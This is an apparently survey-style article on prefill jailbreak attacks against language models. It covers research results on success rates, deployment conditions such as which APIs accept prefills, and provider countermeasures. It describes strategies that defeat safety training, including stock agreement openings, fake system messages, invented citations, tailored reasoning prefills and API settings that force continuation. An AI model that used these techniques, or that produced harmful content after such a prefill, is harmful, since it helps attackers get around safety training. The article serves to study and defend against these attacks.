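Qi and colleagues prefilled the Llama-2 chat model's responses with the first tokens of harmful answers they had collected. The attack success rate was close to zero without a prefill, 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, and doubling the prefill from 20 to 40 added only 0.9 percentage points. This matches the measured divergence, which was also concentrated in the first few tokens.

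If safety training had no effect after the opening, models with and without it should respond to the same prefill in the same way. *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared Vicuna-13B with a version that had no safety training. The safety-trained model was no more resistant at any prefill length tested. However, six prefilled tokens were enough to make Vicuna-13B comply with about 90% of requests, so it had little resistance to measure. Llama-2-13B complied with only about 20% of the same requests, which suggests that some safety training has an effect beyond the opening.

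Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, tested newer models and much longer prefills. One condition used a single stock sentence of agreement for every request, followed by the number that starts a list. The other used a deep prefill of 500 tokens. The ranges below cover three sets of harmful requests:

| Model, with no added defence | No prefill | Stock opening | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2–10% | 54–65% | 88–90% |
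| Gemma 4 E4B | 0–5% | 81–89% | 91–94% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0–1% | 64–79% | 83–92% |

These are small models, and the last two columns differ in more than length. The stock opening is generic, while the deep prefill is the first 500 tokens of a full answer to the specific request, written by another model altered not to refuse. The higher success rates could come from the extra length, the relevant content or both. Struppek and colleagues, who ran the largest study of prefill attacks on open-weight models, list the effect of length as a question for future work.

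The deep prefill is also less useful to an attacker than it looks in the table, because anyone who can produce 500 tokens of a harmful answer already has a model that will write one. With the stock opening, all the harmful content has to come from the model under attack.

### A harmful passage in the middle of a refusal

The simplest reading of shallow alignment implies that a model that has started to refuse should be safe. Lyu and colleagues tested this on a Llama-2 chat model that they had trained further on ordinary refusals. They cut a refusal off at a random point, added the first 25 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue.

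A partial refusal before the harmful text gave almost no protection. With 25 harmful tokens, the attack succeeded 76.6% of the time when they followed a partial refusal and 75.3% of the time when they began the reply. With 100 tokens, the rates were 85.8% and 84.3%. Qi and colleagues propose training the model to recover from harmful openings, but this remedy worked less well when the harmful text came later.

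Lyu and colleagues conclude that depth does not fully describe the problem. Their result is consistent with the earlier measurements by Qi and colleagues, who found that a chat model behaves much like its base model once it is partway through a harmful answer. Lyu and colleagues also show that the most recent text can outweigh an earlier refusal. A base model continues an apology because the apology is the most recent text, and the same tendency makes a chat model continue a set of instructions.

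### What happens inside the model during a prefill

Yang and colleagues also looked at the model's internal state as it processed a prefill, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. For every token, each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers, and the lens estimates which words those numbers make the model more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text. Yang and colleagues' refusal signal measures how strongly the numbers promote words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "unable". The harmfulness signal does the same for words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Each signal's zero point is its average over 500 harmless requests and their replies.

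Both signals weakened as the model read the prefill. By the end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level of a harmless request. The harmfulness signal was still above that level and remained detectable as the model wrote its continuation. The refusal signal recovered more strongly during the continuation when an attack failed than when it succeeded. Yang and colleagues call this pattern refusal-state erosion.

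The measurements don't establish that the attack leaves the model's recognition of harm intact and disables whatever would make it refuse. A falling refusal signal may only show that the model is about to write the first step of a procedure instead of "sorry", and the attack success rate already shows that refusals have become less likely. A harmfulness signal that researchers can read also does not necessarily affect what the model writes next.

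Changing the internal state is a better test of cause and effect than reading it. Yang and colleagues' J-Anchor defence pushes the refusal signal back up. With it, attacks using the stock opening succeeded on at most 3.8% of one set of requests for each of four models. Pushing the state in random directions instead left success rates of 35% to 50% on three of the models, so the direction mattered for those three. On Gemma 4, random directions also reduced success to 0.3%, so the result gives no reason to think the refusal signal is special in that model. A low success rate alone also doesn't show whether a model refused or stopped writing usable text.

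*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and read the model's internal state there. At these markers, harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart as the replies went on. The last token of the reply gave a much weaker signal. The information about harm therefore seems to remain available, but to be clearest where a new turn would begin, which is also where the model has learned to refuse.

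All this evidence comes from particular models and methods of analyzing them, so it may not apply more widely. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives a similar warning about the related idea that safety training changes how a model responds more than what it knows. Researchers have found components linked to refusal in some model families, but that does not show that safety as a whole is a separate filter added on top.

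### Replies that turn back

Some models recover after a harmful opening, as Gemma-7B often did in the sockpuppetting experiments. This should hardly ever happen if safety training changed only the first few tokens. But recoveries can be common even when the average divergence at later tokens is low, which makes the training look shallow on a graph. Suppose a chat model has a 1% chance of starting a refusal at each token of a harmful answer, and its base model has a one-in-a-million chance. The divergence at each token would be only about 0.08, compared with 4.6 in the earlier example, but the chance of at least one attempt to refuse over 100 tokens would be 63%.

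Another kind of reversal occurs in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning in a marked section before the final answer. An attacker can prefill that section. When Struppek and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and several other models, successful attacks typically produced harmful text in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal in the final answer. The models' tendency to refuse at the start of a response seems to apply again after the marker that ends the reasoning. This fits the shallow-alignment account if "first few tokens" includes the first tokens after such a marker.

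GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, fits this pattern less well. Even when Struppek and colleagues prefilled the start of its reasoning, it usually explained briefly why a harmful request was not allowed and then refused. Its training evidently still affects what it writes after the attacker's text ends, at least in the reasoning section.

### Why some openings fail

The wording of a prefill greatly affects whether it works. Across six recent models and configurations, Struppek and colleagues found that a generic offer of help succeeded on 19.6% of requests, while one that named the request succeeded on 47.1%. Openings written backwards or broken up with punctuation were among the weakest, though they also fill the positions where the model would normally refuse. So a prefill must do more than get the model past those positions.

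The model's tendency to write coherent text explains this better than position does. After "Sure, I can help you with that", the model can avoid the harmful answer without contradicting itself by offering a safer alternative or asking what the user needs. An opening that names the request leaves fewer natural ways to do that. Garbled text gives the model little to continue, and it may be unlike anything the model would write in its own replies. The 2023 "Hello!" test on GPT-4 was consistent with this explanation, since a greeting neither refuses the request nor commits the model to an answer.

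## What does a prefill attack assume about the deployment?

Researchers who attack an open-weight model control every token it reads. Someone attacking a deployed model often controls much less. For a prefill attack to work there, five things have to be true:

1. The attacker can write text in the assistant role.
2. The server has the model continue that text instead of opening a new turn.
3. The model doesn't have to reason before it answers, or the attacker can write the reasoning as well.
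4. No filter stops the request or the reply.
5. The attacker is the API caller, and not merely the user of an application that someone else built.

### Continuing a message or opening a new one

Chat APIs usually let callers include assistant messages, because the caller's program resends the whole conversation with each request. A caller can therefore also include replies the model never generated. The first condition is easy to meet on most APIs, but the second depends on how the server treats the last message.

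Hugging Face's software library has a separate setting for each behaviour. `add_generation_prompt` adds the markers that start a new message, and `continue_final_message` removes the markers that would end the last one. Turning on both returns an error.

Programs that serve open-weight models over a network have adopted the same pair of settings, and they usually start a new turn unless the caller asks otherwise. SGLang leaves continuation off by default, and so does vLLM, according to an automated answer on its forum (*when applying chat template to messages, will vllm set generation_prompt=True itself?*). With these defaults, the program treats a half-written assistant message as finished, and the model starts another message after it.

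Anyone who runs the server can easily change the default. Who controls the setting matters more when one group runs the server and another sends the requests. A third program, llama.cpp, lets a request override the operator's prefill option, according to *server, webui*, the note on a May 2026 code change. If the request includes the right pair of settings, the server continues the last message whatever the operator chose, so turning the option off doesn't reliably block prefills.

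### Reasoning before the answer

A reasoning model reasons before it answers, so a caller who prefills the answer is writing text that has to follow reasoning the model hasn't produced yet. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude’s response* ruled out prefilling with extended thinking on. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers can no longer turn thinking off on that model, so the 2025 rule alone would exclude prefills there.

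Other interfaces let the caller write the reasoning too. In thinking mode, DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* has a beta field where the caller can supply the reasoning for a prefilled answer. Hugging Face lets the caller choose the reasoning field as the one the model continues. A reasoning stage is a firm obstacle only where the caller can't write in it. Even where the caller can, the model may refuse in its final answer, as Struppek and colleagues often saw.

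### Filters, callers and users

A filter is a separate program that checks the request, the reply or both. Claude Opus 5.5 has safety classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, and when a request is declined, the API reports "refusal" as the reason the reply stopped. The billing rules in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) distinguish refusals before any output from refusals partway through a reply, so a model can still be cut off after it has started to comply.

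Customers can add their own filters. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a feature for business customers that holds each prompt until the customer's security server allows or denies it. A prefill doesn't directly change a separate filter's decision, although a filter that processes the whole conversation will also process the prefill.

The last condition is that the attacker can add an assistant message to the message list. In most applications, the developer's program builds this list and puts whatever the user types into a user message, so the user can't add an assistant message even if the application uses an API that accepts prefills.

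Every user of a writing tool can prefill if its developer puts the user's opening text directly into the assistant's turn. Huawei Cloud (2026) suggests using prefix completion, its name for prefilling, to help authors finish stories and to write the rest of an email from its beginning.

The provider can also close an API caller's account, which limits repeated attempts. Until October 2026, a company that resold access to Claude could lose its own access because of one customer's behaviour. Since then, such companies have been able to tell Anthropic which customer each request is for, so that a ban can apply to that customer alone.

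### One message list in four deployments

Take the earlier list again, which asks for three European rivers as JSON and ends with `{"rivers": [` in the assistant's turn.

With **self-hosted open weights**, the developer downloads a model and turns on `continue_final_message`. As before, the model's next word is probably "Danube". vLLM also has a function that applies no template, so the developer can skip the message list and write the whole string, including the markers. There is no filter unless the developer installs one. The developer controls everything the attack depends on except the model's training.

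**A prefill-enabled API.** DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* tells the caller to send the request to a separate beta address and set `prefix` to true on the last message. The model then continues the list, as the self-hosted one did. The caller chooses the opening words, but DeepSeek runs the server and can add filters or close the account. In the guide's example, the user asks for a sorting program and the prefill opens a block of Python code. The caller also makes the block's closing marks a stopping point, so the reply ends before the model can add an explanation.

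**An API that rejects prefills.** On Claude 4.6 or any later Claude model, the same list produces a 400 error, the standard web code for an invalid request. A user of Google's coding tool Antigravity posted the error text in June 2026, in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*. According to the text, the conversation "must end with a user message". The caller gets no reply from the model, so the wording of the prefill makes no difference.

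In a consumer chat product, the user has only a text box. If the user pastes in the entire message list, including the part labelled "assistant", all of it becomes the content of one user message. The application adds its own instructions, and the template opens a new assistant turn. The model might still begin with `{"rivers": [` because the pasted text shows the format, but it has to generate those tokens itself.

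Some chat pages let users continue the model's last reply. The web interface of llama.cpp, for example, has a Continue button that sends the two settings needed to resume it. If such a page also lets users edit the reply first, they can prefill without writing code.

### When software adds a user turn

Developers often put other software between their program and the model, and this software may change the message list. For example, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes a fix in Agno, a toolkit for building AI agents, that adds a user message whenever the list ends with an assistant message and the model doesn't support prefills. Users of Pipecat, a toolkit for voice applications, ran into the error this fix addresses when Claude Sonnet 4.6 called tools. In the bug report *Tool calls fail on Claude 4.6 models*, jcbjoe suggests adding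 a blank message and notes that LiveKit, a similar project, chose the same solution.

After this change, the message list in the rivers example has three entries: the request, the half-written JSON and a user message that may be blank. The template ends the assistant turn after the JSON as if the reply were complete, inserts the new user turn and then opens another assistant turn. The API accepts the list because it ends with a user message. But the bracket is now in the conversation history, so the model can begin its new reply with "Here are three European rivers" instead of continuing from the bracket.

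For a harmful request, the model again writes the first tokens of a reply, where safety training has the most effect. The attacker's words may still influence the model as part of the history, but it can refuse without breaking off a sentence of its own.

In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax offers another workaround, a small program that removes the last assistant message and adds an instruction to the system prompt to start the reply with that message's text. This may be good enough for extracting a name from a document, but it turns the prefill into a request, which the model can decline.

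These conversions could mislead anyone who tests a model's safety through such software. The test program sends a prefill, the model refuses, and the log records a failed prefill attack, even though the model never received a prefill. A tester needs to check the final string or message list that reaches the model, not just the one the test program sent.

### Which services accept prefills

Support differs between providers and between models from the same provider, and it can change within months. The table gives the latest date for which there is evidence in each case:

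| Service or software | Does it continue a half-written assistant message? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, models before Claude 4.6 | Yes | November 2026 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4.6 and later | No, returns a 400 error | November 2026 |
| Claude 4.6 and later on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI | No | April 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Yes, in beta | June 2026 |
| Huawei Cloud | Yes, with extra settings in the request | August 2026 |
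| Mistral | Yes, according to LiteLLM | May 2026 |
| Groq | Yes, according to a reply on its forum | Undated |
| Google, Gemini 2.0 | Yes, in tests by Li and colleagues | 2025 |
| vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp | Yes, if the request turns it on | May 2026 for llama.cpp; others undated |

The entries for Mistral and Groq have weaker sources than the rest. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, from the manual of a program that sends requests to many providers, lists DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic as supporting prefills. It still listed Anthropic without qualification three months after the first Claude model had stopped accepting them, so its entry for Mistral could be out of date too. The Groq reply is in a forum thread, *Add_generation_prompt and continue_final_message parameters*, where a customer complains that Groq's version of prefilling "kind of works" but needs its own code.

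The Gemini entry shows only that those models continued a prefill when researchers tried it. It doesn't show that Google supports the feature or that newer Gemini models behave the same way.

Many providers advertise an OpenAI-compatible API, but developers can't tell from that whether prefilling works. DeepSeek's example uses OpenAI's client library and adds a `prefix` field to the message. Huawei Cloud's OpenAI-compatible interface instead needs two extra settings, the same two that vLLM and SGLang use. A program written for one of these services may therefore send another an ordinary assistant message instead of a prefill, without anyone noticing.

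For OpenAI's own models, or for a reseller such as OpenRouter that passes requests to many hosts, the simplest check is to send the rivers list a few times. A model that is continuing the text will nearly always start with the name of a river, while one that has opened a new turn will often repeat the bracket or write an introduction. The check isn't perfect, since a model in a new turn can also pick up where the last message ended. With a reseller, the result could also depend on which host handles the request.

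DeepSeek has moved in the opposite direction from Anthropic. It introduced prefix completion in July 2024, in an update that DeepSeek (2024) presented as a way to get more out of its models. By mid-2026 the feature was still in beta, and DeepSeek's guide showed it working with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Why Anthropic withdrew prefilling, and what replaced it

Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, was the first Claude model without prefilling. Sonnet 4.6 followed on 17 February, and the Haiku line dropped prefilling with Haiku 5.5 in October. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains the change by saying that models are now intelligent enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most tasks that used prefilling no longer need it. This explanation doesn't mention jailbreaks or any other security concern.

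The withdrawal applies only to an assistant message at the end of the list. Callers can still put assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation. Older models still accept prefills, but Anthropic is retiring some of them. In August 2026 it retired Opus 4.1 and still listed Haiku 4.5 as a current model. It also scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November.

Developers lost a way to fix the first characters of a reply exactly. For each common use, Anthropic recommends a replacement:

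| What developers used prefills for | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|
| Getting JSON or another fixed format | Structured outputs, which constrain the reply to a format the developer defines |
| Sorting text into categories | Structured outputs, or a tool with a fixed list of labels |
| Skipping the introduction | An instruction in the system prompt; delete any introduction that still appears |
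| Avoiding unnecessary refusals | A clear request, since newer models refuse more appropriately |
| Resuming an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes the end of the reply and asks the model to continue |
| Reminding the model of its role or context in a long conversation | Reminders in user messages, or context supplied through tools |

The fourth row is the legitimate counterpart of a prefill attack. When a model kept refusing a harmless medical or legal question, a developer could write the start of the reply and let the model continue. This worked for the same reason the attack does, and the API could not distinguish the two by the form of the request.

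Structured outputs are the closest substitute for prefilling an opening brace. Anthropic launched them in beta in November 2025, and they left beta on its own API on 29 January 2026, a week before Opus 4.6 came out. They are more reliable than a prefilled brace because they constrain the whole reply, not just its beginning. They are less convenient for informal uses, such as ending a sentence at "because" to see how the model completes it.

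The change also broke programs whose developers hadn't meant to use prefilling. In *Bug*, a report on Google's developer forum, a user of Antigravity describes sessions with Claude that ran normally for several turns and then failed. The user suspects that Antigravity had built a history that ended with an assistant message. One session used 130 credits and produced nothing useful before it failed. The Pipecat failures were similar.

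One developer, ProAndMax, complains that there was no deprecation period, during which the old method would still work but developers would know it was ending. Older models still supported prefilling, so programs failed only when they switched to a new model. But a developer with prefills throughout a large program would still have had to find and rewrite each one before upgrading. By March 2026, the web address of the old prefill guide led to Anthropic's general introduction to prompting.

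### Limits on editing the context around Claude's reasoning

Later in 2026, Anthropic also restricted how callers can change earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that when Claude reasons before it answers, the API returns the reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block". The caller can't read the block, but sends it back with the next request so that Claude can use its earlier reasoning.

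Because the caller resends the whole conversation, it was possible to keep the block and change the messages before it. Anthropic says a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning this way.

The stated purpose of the new limits is to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output, especially its reasoning. Anthropic says that distillers often work on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts, and that the models they train can gain dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards.

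The API now checks that the system prompt, the tools and the messages before a thinking block are the same as when Claude produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error. Developers can choose to have the API drop the affected blocks instead. Claude then answers without that reasoning, which can take significantly more output tokens.

The check began with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies to accounts created since 31 August, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, it applies to every account.

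Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also tie each thinking block to the account that created it and any linked accounts. If another account sends the block, the API drops it without returning an error. This helps protect private information when a transcript leaks and makes it harder for distillers to continue from a new account after a ban.

Ordinary developers also edit earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation, insert a reminder or change the available tools. Anthropic has added features that let them do this without triggering the error. Claude.ai users don't have to change anything, because the product manages the blocks for them.

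These models already rejected prefilling, so none of this was needed to stop it. Callers can still write their own assistant messages earlier in the conversation, but the check now applies if they add or change one before an existing thinking block.

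## How exposed are open-weight models to prefill attacks?

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can attempt a prefill attack, so the model's training is the only defense. A well-chosen prefill overcomes that training in most of the models researchers have tested since 2023.

### Priming attacks, OPRA and AdaPPA

Zou and colleagues designed GCG for an attacker who can change only the user's message. In *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) considered that restriction unnecessary for open-weight models. They assumed only that the attacker can give the model any text and see which token it predicts next. They called prefill attacks "priming attacks".

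They compared the stock opening with a longer one that also starts the answer and breaks off in mid-sentence. They expected a model to have more trouble switching to a refusal after the longer opening. For a request about rivers, it might be "Sure, here are three European rivers. The longest of them is the". A base Llama-2 model wrote these openings in about a second each. They estimate that a search like GCG can take one to two hours per request.

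The table shows the success rates on 485 harmful requests, according to an automated judge called Llama Guard:

| Model | No attack | Stock opening | Opening that starts the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | About 20% | 66% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 23% | 51% |
| Vicuna-7B | 6% | 85% | 86% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 85% | 86% |

The extra words made a large difference on Llama-2 and almost none on Vicuna, which already complied after the stock opening. The Llama-2 figures are probably too low. One member of the team read the 7B model's replies and put the success rates at 35% for the stock opening and 91% for the longer one. Llama Guard had missed about a third of the harmful replies to the longer opening, apparently because it reacted to phrases such as "I'm sorry" wherever they appeared. Vega and colleagues found it much harder to get a good harmful answer than just any harmful answer.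 Some of the successful replies were very general, and some may have been wrong.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks*, tested how much the position of a reply's opening words affects an attack's success. Their attack, OPRA, prompts the target model for the opening it would use when willing to help, then fits the harmful request into that opening. On Llama-3-8B, an opening of this kind succeeded 1% to 2% of the time at the end of the user's message and about 50% of the time as a prefill. (Their chart of this comparison gives 58% and 69% for prefills, but those numbers match their results for a variant that also changes the user's message.) The model's attention to the opening was also much higher when it was in the model's own reply. As in other studies, the success rates depend heavily on the judge. On one set of requests,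 OPRA's success rate on Llama-2-7B was 100% when measured by string matching and 53% when measured by a trained classifier.

*AdaPPA* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts a harmless passage before the harmful one in the prefill, on the theory that a model is less likely to refuse once it seems to have finished a safe reply. On the small model ChatGLM3-6B, prefilling harmful text alone succeeded on 27% to 30% of requests, and adding the safe passage raised this to between 57% and 65%. The full method, which also rewords the request, reached 94% to 98% on ChatGLM3, Vicuna and Baichuan2, but only 28% to 31% on three Llama models. The 47% improvement on Llama-2 claimed in the abstract seems to be the relative increase from 19% to 28% on the 13B version, a gain of nine percentage points.

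It is also unclear whether Lv and colleagues always put their text in the model's reply. They describe the method as prefilling the model's output, but they also say it relies on the model following instructions, which suggests that at least some of the text was in the user's message. If so, their results partly measure the effect of an ordinary jailbreak prompt.

### The FAR.AI study

Most early studies tried one or two kinds of prefill on a few models. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at the non-profit FAR.AI published a much larger test. It covered 50 models from six providers, but that count is "across prefill and no-prefill settings", so there may be fewer distinct models. The main request set, ClearHarm, contains 179 unambiguously harmful requests and is focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

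For each request, the researchers prepared 23 kinds of prefill, which they call strategies, with five variants of each. They generated 20 of these with a version of Google's Gemma 3 27B that had been altered not to refuse, and the other three with a short program that garbled an ordinary statement of agreement. A reply counted as a success only if two automated judges both rated it as strongly harmful. Each model also got 115 attempts at every request with no prefill.

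Struppek and colleagues report two success rates. The best-strategy rate is the highest rate that any single strategy achieves, counting a request as broken if any of that strategy's five variants works. The any-strategy rate counts a request as broken if any of the 115 prefills works. For example, if one strategy breaks requests 1 to 6 out of ten and another breaks requests 5 to 10, the best-strategy rate is 60% and the any-strategy rate is 100%.

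The any-strategy rate describes a persistent attacker. On the attacker's own machine, 115 attempts take only computing time, and nobody monitors them. But the attacker also has to recognise the good answer among the 115, which could be difficult for someone who is asking because they lack the knowledge. The best-strategy rate is closer to what someone would get by picking one published method and trying it five times. It still somewhat overstates that person's chances, because it uses whichever strategy worked best on that model.

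The table gives both rates for some of the larger models, next to the same number of attempts without a prefill:

| Model | No prefill, 5 attempts | No prefill, 115 attempts | Best strategy | Any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 54% | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| Qwen3 32B | 28% | 66% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 6% | 7% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen3-2507 Instruct 235B | 1% | 1% | 88% | 97% |
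| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 1% | 1% | 32% | 75% |

GLM-4.7 had a best-strategy rate of 74%, while Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B had rates above 90%. The paper's text also lists Qwen3-Next Instruct as above 90%, but its table gives 87.2%. The any-strategy rate was close to 100% for nearly all the large recent models, with Qwen3-Next Thinking the clear exception.

DeepSeek-R1 answered 83% of the requests at least once without a prefill, so its 99% with a prefill is mostly a sign of weak refusal training. The two Instruct models refused almost every request 115 times in a row without a prefill, so prefilling accounts for nearly all of the attack's success on them.

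The results also don't depend on the subject of the requests. On a second set of 313 requests, covering fraud, hate, disinformation and other harms, the any-strategy rate was 92% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 80% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

### Size helps with refusals but not with prefills

In the priming study, Llama-2-13B resisted the longer opening better than the 7B model did, which suggested that larger models might be safer. The FAR.AI results don't support this. The clearest evidence comes from the Qwen3 family with the reasoning stage skipped, because those models range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters:

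| Qwen3 model | No prefill, 115 attempts | Any strategy | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 68.7% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| 4B | 15.6% | 94.4% | 83.2% |
| 14B | 7.8% | 96.1% | 89.4% |
| 32B | 8.9% | 96.6% | 91.1% |

The larger models were much better at refusing when they wrote their own opening, but slightly worse against prefills. The any-strategy values are so close to 100% that real differences could be obscured, but the best-strategy values are further from 100% and also rise with model size. The shallow-alignment account would predict this pattern.

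In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, the any-strategy rate rose from 70% at 4 billion parameters to 84% at 235 billion. Struppek and colleagues wonder whether the larger models' mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, contributed to this. However, the mixture-of-experts model in the ordinary Qwen3 family resisted attacks slightly better than the 32B model, which uses all of its parameters, so there isn't much of a pattern.

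### The stock opening is a weak test

Prefills that agreed to the request by naming it succeeded more than twice as often as generic agreement, but other strategies did better still. The three best were an imitation of an internal system message, an invented scholarly citation on the topic, and a heading that announced instructions. They succeeded on between 67% and 74% of requests, averaged over six large models and configurations. Rankings differed between models. For example, switching to another language worked particularly well on GPT-OSS and Kimi-K2-Thinking.

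A developer who tests a model only with the prefill "Sure, I can help you with that" could wrongly conclude that it resists prefill attacks. Comparisons between studies can mislead for the same reason, since one study could report a 20% attack success rate with a generic opening and another could report 90% for the same model with the best of 23 strategies.

### Where the prefill falls in a reasoning model

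Struppek and colleagues tried two prefill attacks on reasoning models. In one, the attacker writes the start of the reasoning. In the other, the attacker leaves the reasoning stage empty and writes the start of the final answer.

On older Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-R1, skipping the reasoning worked about as well as prefilling it, and sometimes better, but the answers were often less detailed. Newer Qwen models mostly kept reasoning after the marker that was supposed to end it.

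The prefill's placement made the largest difference on GPT-OSS-120B. Even the any-strategy rate was only 25% when the prefill was in the reasoning, but it was at least 99% when the reasoning was left empty and the prefill was in the final answer. GPT-OSS seems to have learned to check requests against its rules while it reasons, and it has little other protection when the reasoning is skipped.

Skipping the reasoning stage also made GPT-OSS worse at hard problems. Without a prefill, it solved 96.2% of a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. With the reasoning left empty, almost every strategy lowered this by 10 to 54 percentage points, and the three that worked best on harmful requests lowered it by 17, 38 and 34 points. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the average loss was about 15 points. Qwen3-Next lost little or nothing with most strategies because it still reasoned after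 the prefill.

Attackers can reduce the trade-off between getting a model to comply and preserving its reasoning by tailoring the prefill to that model. Struppek and colleagues wrote a prefill for GPT-OSS that imitated how the model usually begins its reasoning. It succeeded on 92.2% of requests and reduced the loss in mathematics to 4.8 points. They say it took no extensive prompt engineering. A similar prefill for Qwen3-Next Thinking succeeded on 54.8% of requests, up from 32.4% with the best general strategy, and on 83.8% when they also cut the reasoning short.

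### Harmful reasoning followed by a refusal

Struppek and colleagues count an attack as successful if a reasoning model writes harmful instructions in its reasoning, even if it then refuses in its answer. They found that the harmful part was usually well organised, often as numbered steps or working code. Vega and colleagues had applied the same rule to replies that began with harmful content and then changed to a refusal partway through.

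For open-weight models, it seems right to count an attack as successful even if the model refuses after producing harmful content, because whoever runs the model can read every token it writes. The same reply might do no harm in a product that hides the reasoning, if the harmful content appears only there. For a developer who wants to know what training achieved, it makes sense to record these replies separately from full compliance, because a model that refuses in the end has learned something that a fully compliant model hasn't.

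The choice may also affect how robust some models appear. Take Qwen3 14B, and let each judge score the attacks alone:

| Qwen3 14B, best strategy | GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone | Qwen3Guard alone | Both judges on the same reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill in the reasoning | 91% | 98% | 55% |
| Reasoning skipped | 91% | 100% | 89% |

The two judges mostly agree when the attack skips the reasoning. When the prefill is in the reasoning, the best strategy by each judge's scoring works on more than 90% of requests, but the judges accept the same reply much less often. The gap is larger for Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most robust model in the earlier table, which scores 88% and 97% with the separate judges and 32% when both have to agree. The 32% could partly reflect disagreement about replies that contain both harmful reasoning and a refusal. The paper doesn't investigate this, and the judges' best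 strategies may differ, so some of the resistance may well be real. But I think the true figure for a determined attacker is nearer to the any-strategy rate of 75% than to 32%.

### Results on newer models

The models in the FAR.AI study date from 2025 or earlier. Later tests are smaller but have similar results, including the one by Yang and colleagues on small Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that prefills raised attack success by a factor of 3.4 on average, and to as high as 95% on Seed-OSS-36B. It also found that attack text generally worked better at the start of the reply than at the end of the prompt, which is consistent with the OPRA results.

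Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model with 284 billion parameters that came out in April 2026. They ran it through DeepSeek's own API, which lets the caller supply the reasoning as well as the start of the answer. This allowed them to test the two separately and together, with 100 requests and one attempt in each condition:

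| Start of the answer | No reasoning supplied | Harmful reasoning supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Generic agreement | 19% | 65% |
| Agreement that names the request | 56% | 76% |

Prefilling harmful reasoning had no effect on its own, but adding it to the generic opening more than tripled that opening's success. Brůna and colleagues attribute the difference to where the prefilled text stops. The reasoning ended with a complete sentence, so the model started its answer from scratch and could refuse. When the prefill also included an unfinished opening to the answer, the model had much less opportunity to refuse.

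The zero can be reconciled with the FAR.AI finding that prefills in the reasoning often work. The FAR.AI prefills were short, and most of the harmful text appeared in the reasoning that the models then wrote themselves. In this study, the attacker supplied all of the reasoning, and the judge scored only what the model added. In both studies, models that reached a fresh final answer tended to refuse.

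DeepSeek V4 Flash also sometimes recovered. After the generic opening, 22% of its replies contained more than a sentence of harmful material and then broke off. The 19% figure excludes these replies.

The higher numbers should be treated with some caution because an uncensored model wrote the supplied reasoning as a plan for each request, so DeepSeek could have taken some of the substance of its answers from that plan. DeepSeek V4 Flash also judged its own replies. One of the researchers rescored the 100 replies from the generic-agreement condition with supplied reasoning and matched the judge's exact rating on 92, but nobody checked the other conditions by hand.

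### What the answers are worth

All these studies measure whether a model complied, which is easier to establish than whether it gave useful help. The FAR.AI requests are mostly for general information and need little reasoning. None is a specialised technical problem, such as how to carry out a particular chemical conversion under given conditions. Struppek and colleagues expect prefilling to work on specialised requests too, but say that its success and the quality of the answers might differ.

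They also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, which would have taken sensitive expertise. They expect most of them to be largely correct because the same models answer harmless questions accurately. This is reasonable for factual recall, but less convincing for GPT-OSS with its reasoning left empty, because it got so many mathematics problems wrong in that condition.

Manual inspection found that the judges made a few mistakes in both directions. The paper gives no error rate, but says the mistakes don't seem to affect the overall trends. Errors of a few percentage points would hardly matter for a model that goes from 7% to 97%, but they matter more when ranking models that are all above 90%.

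### Prefilling compared with editing the weights

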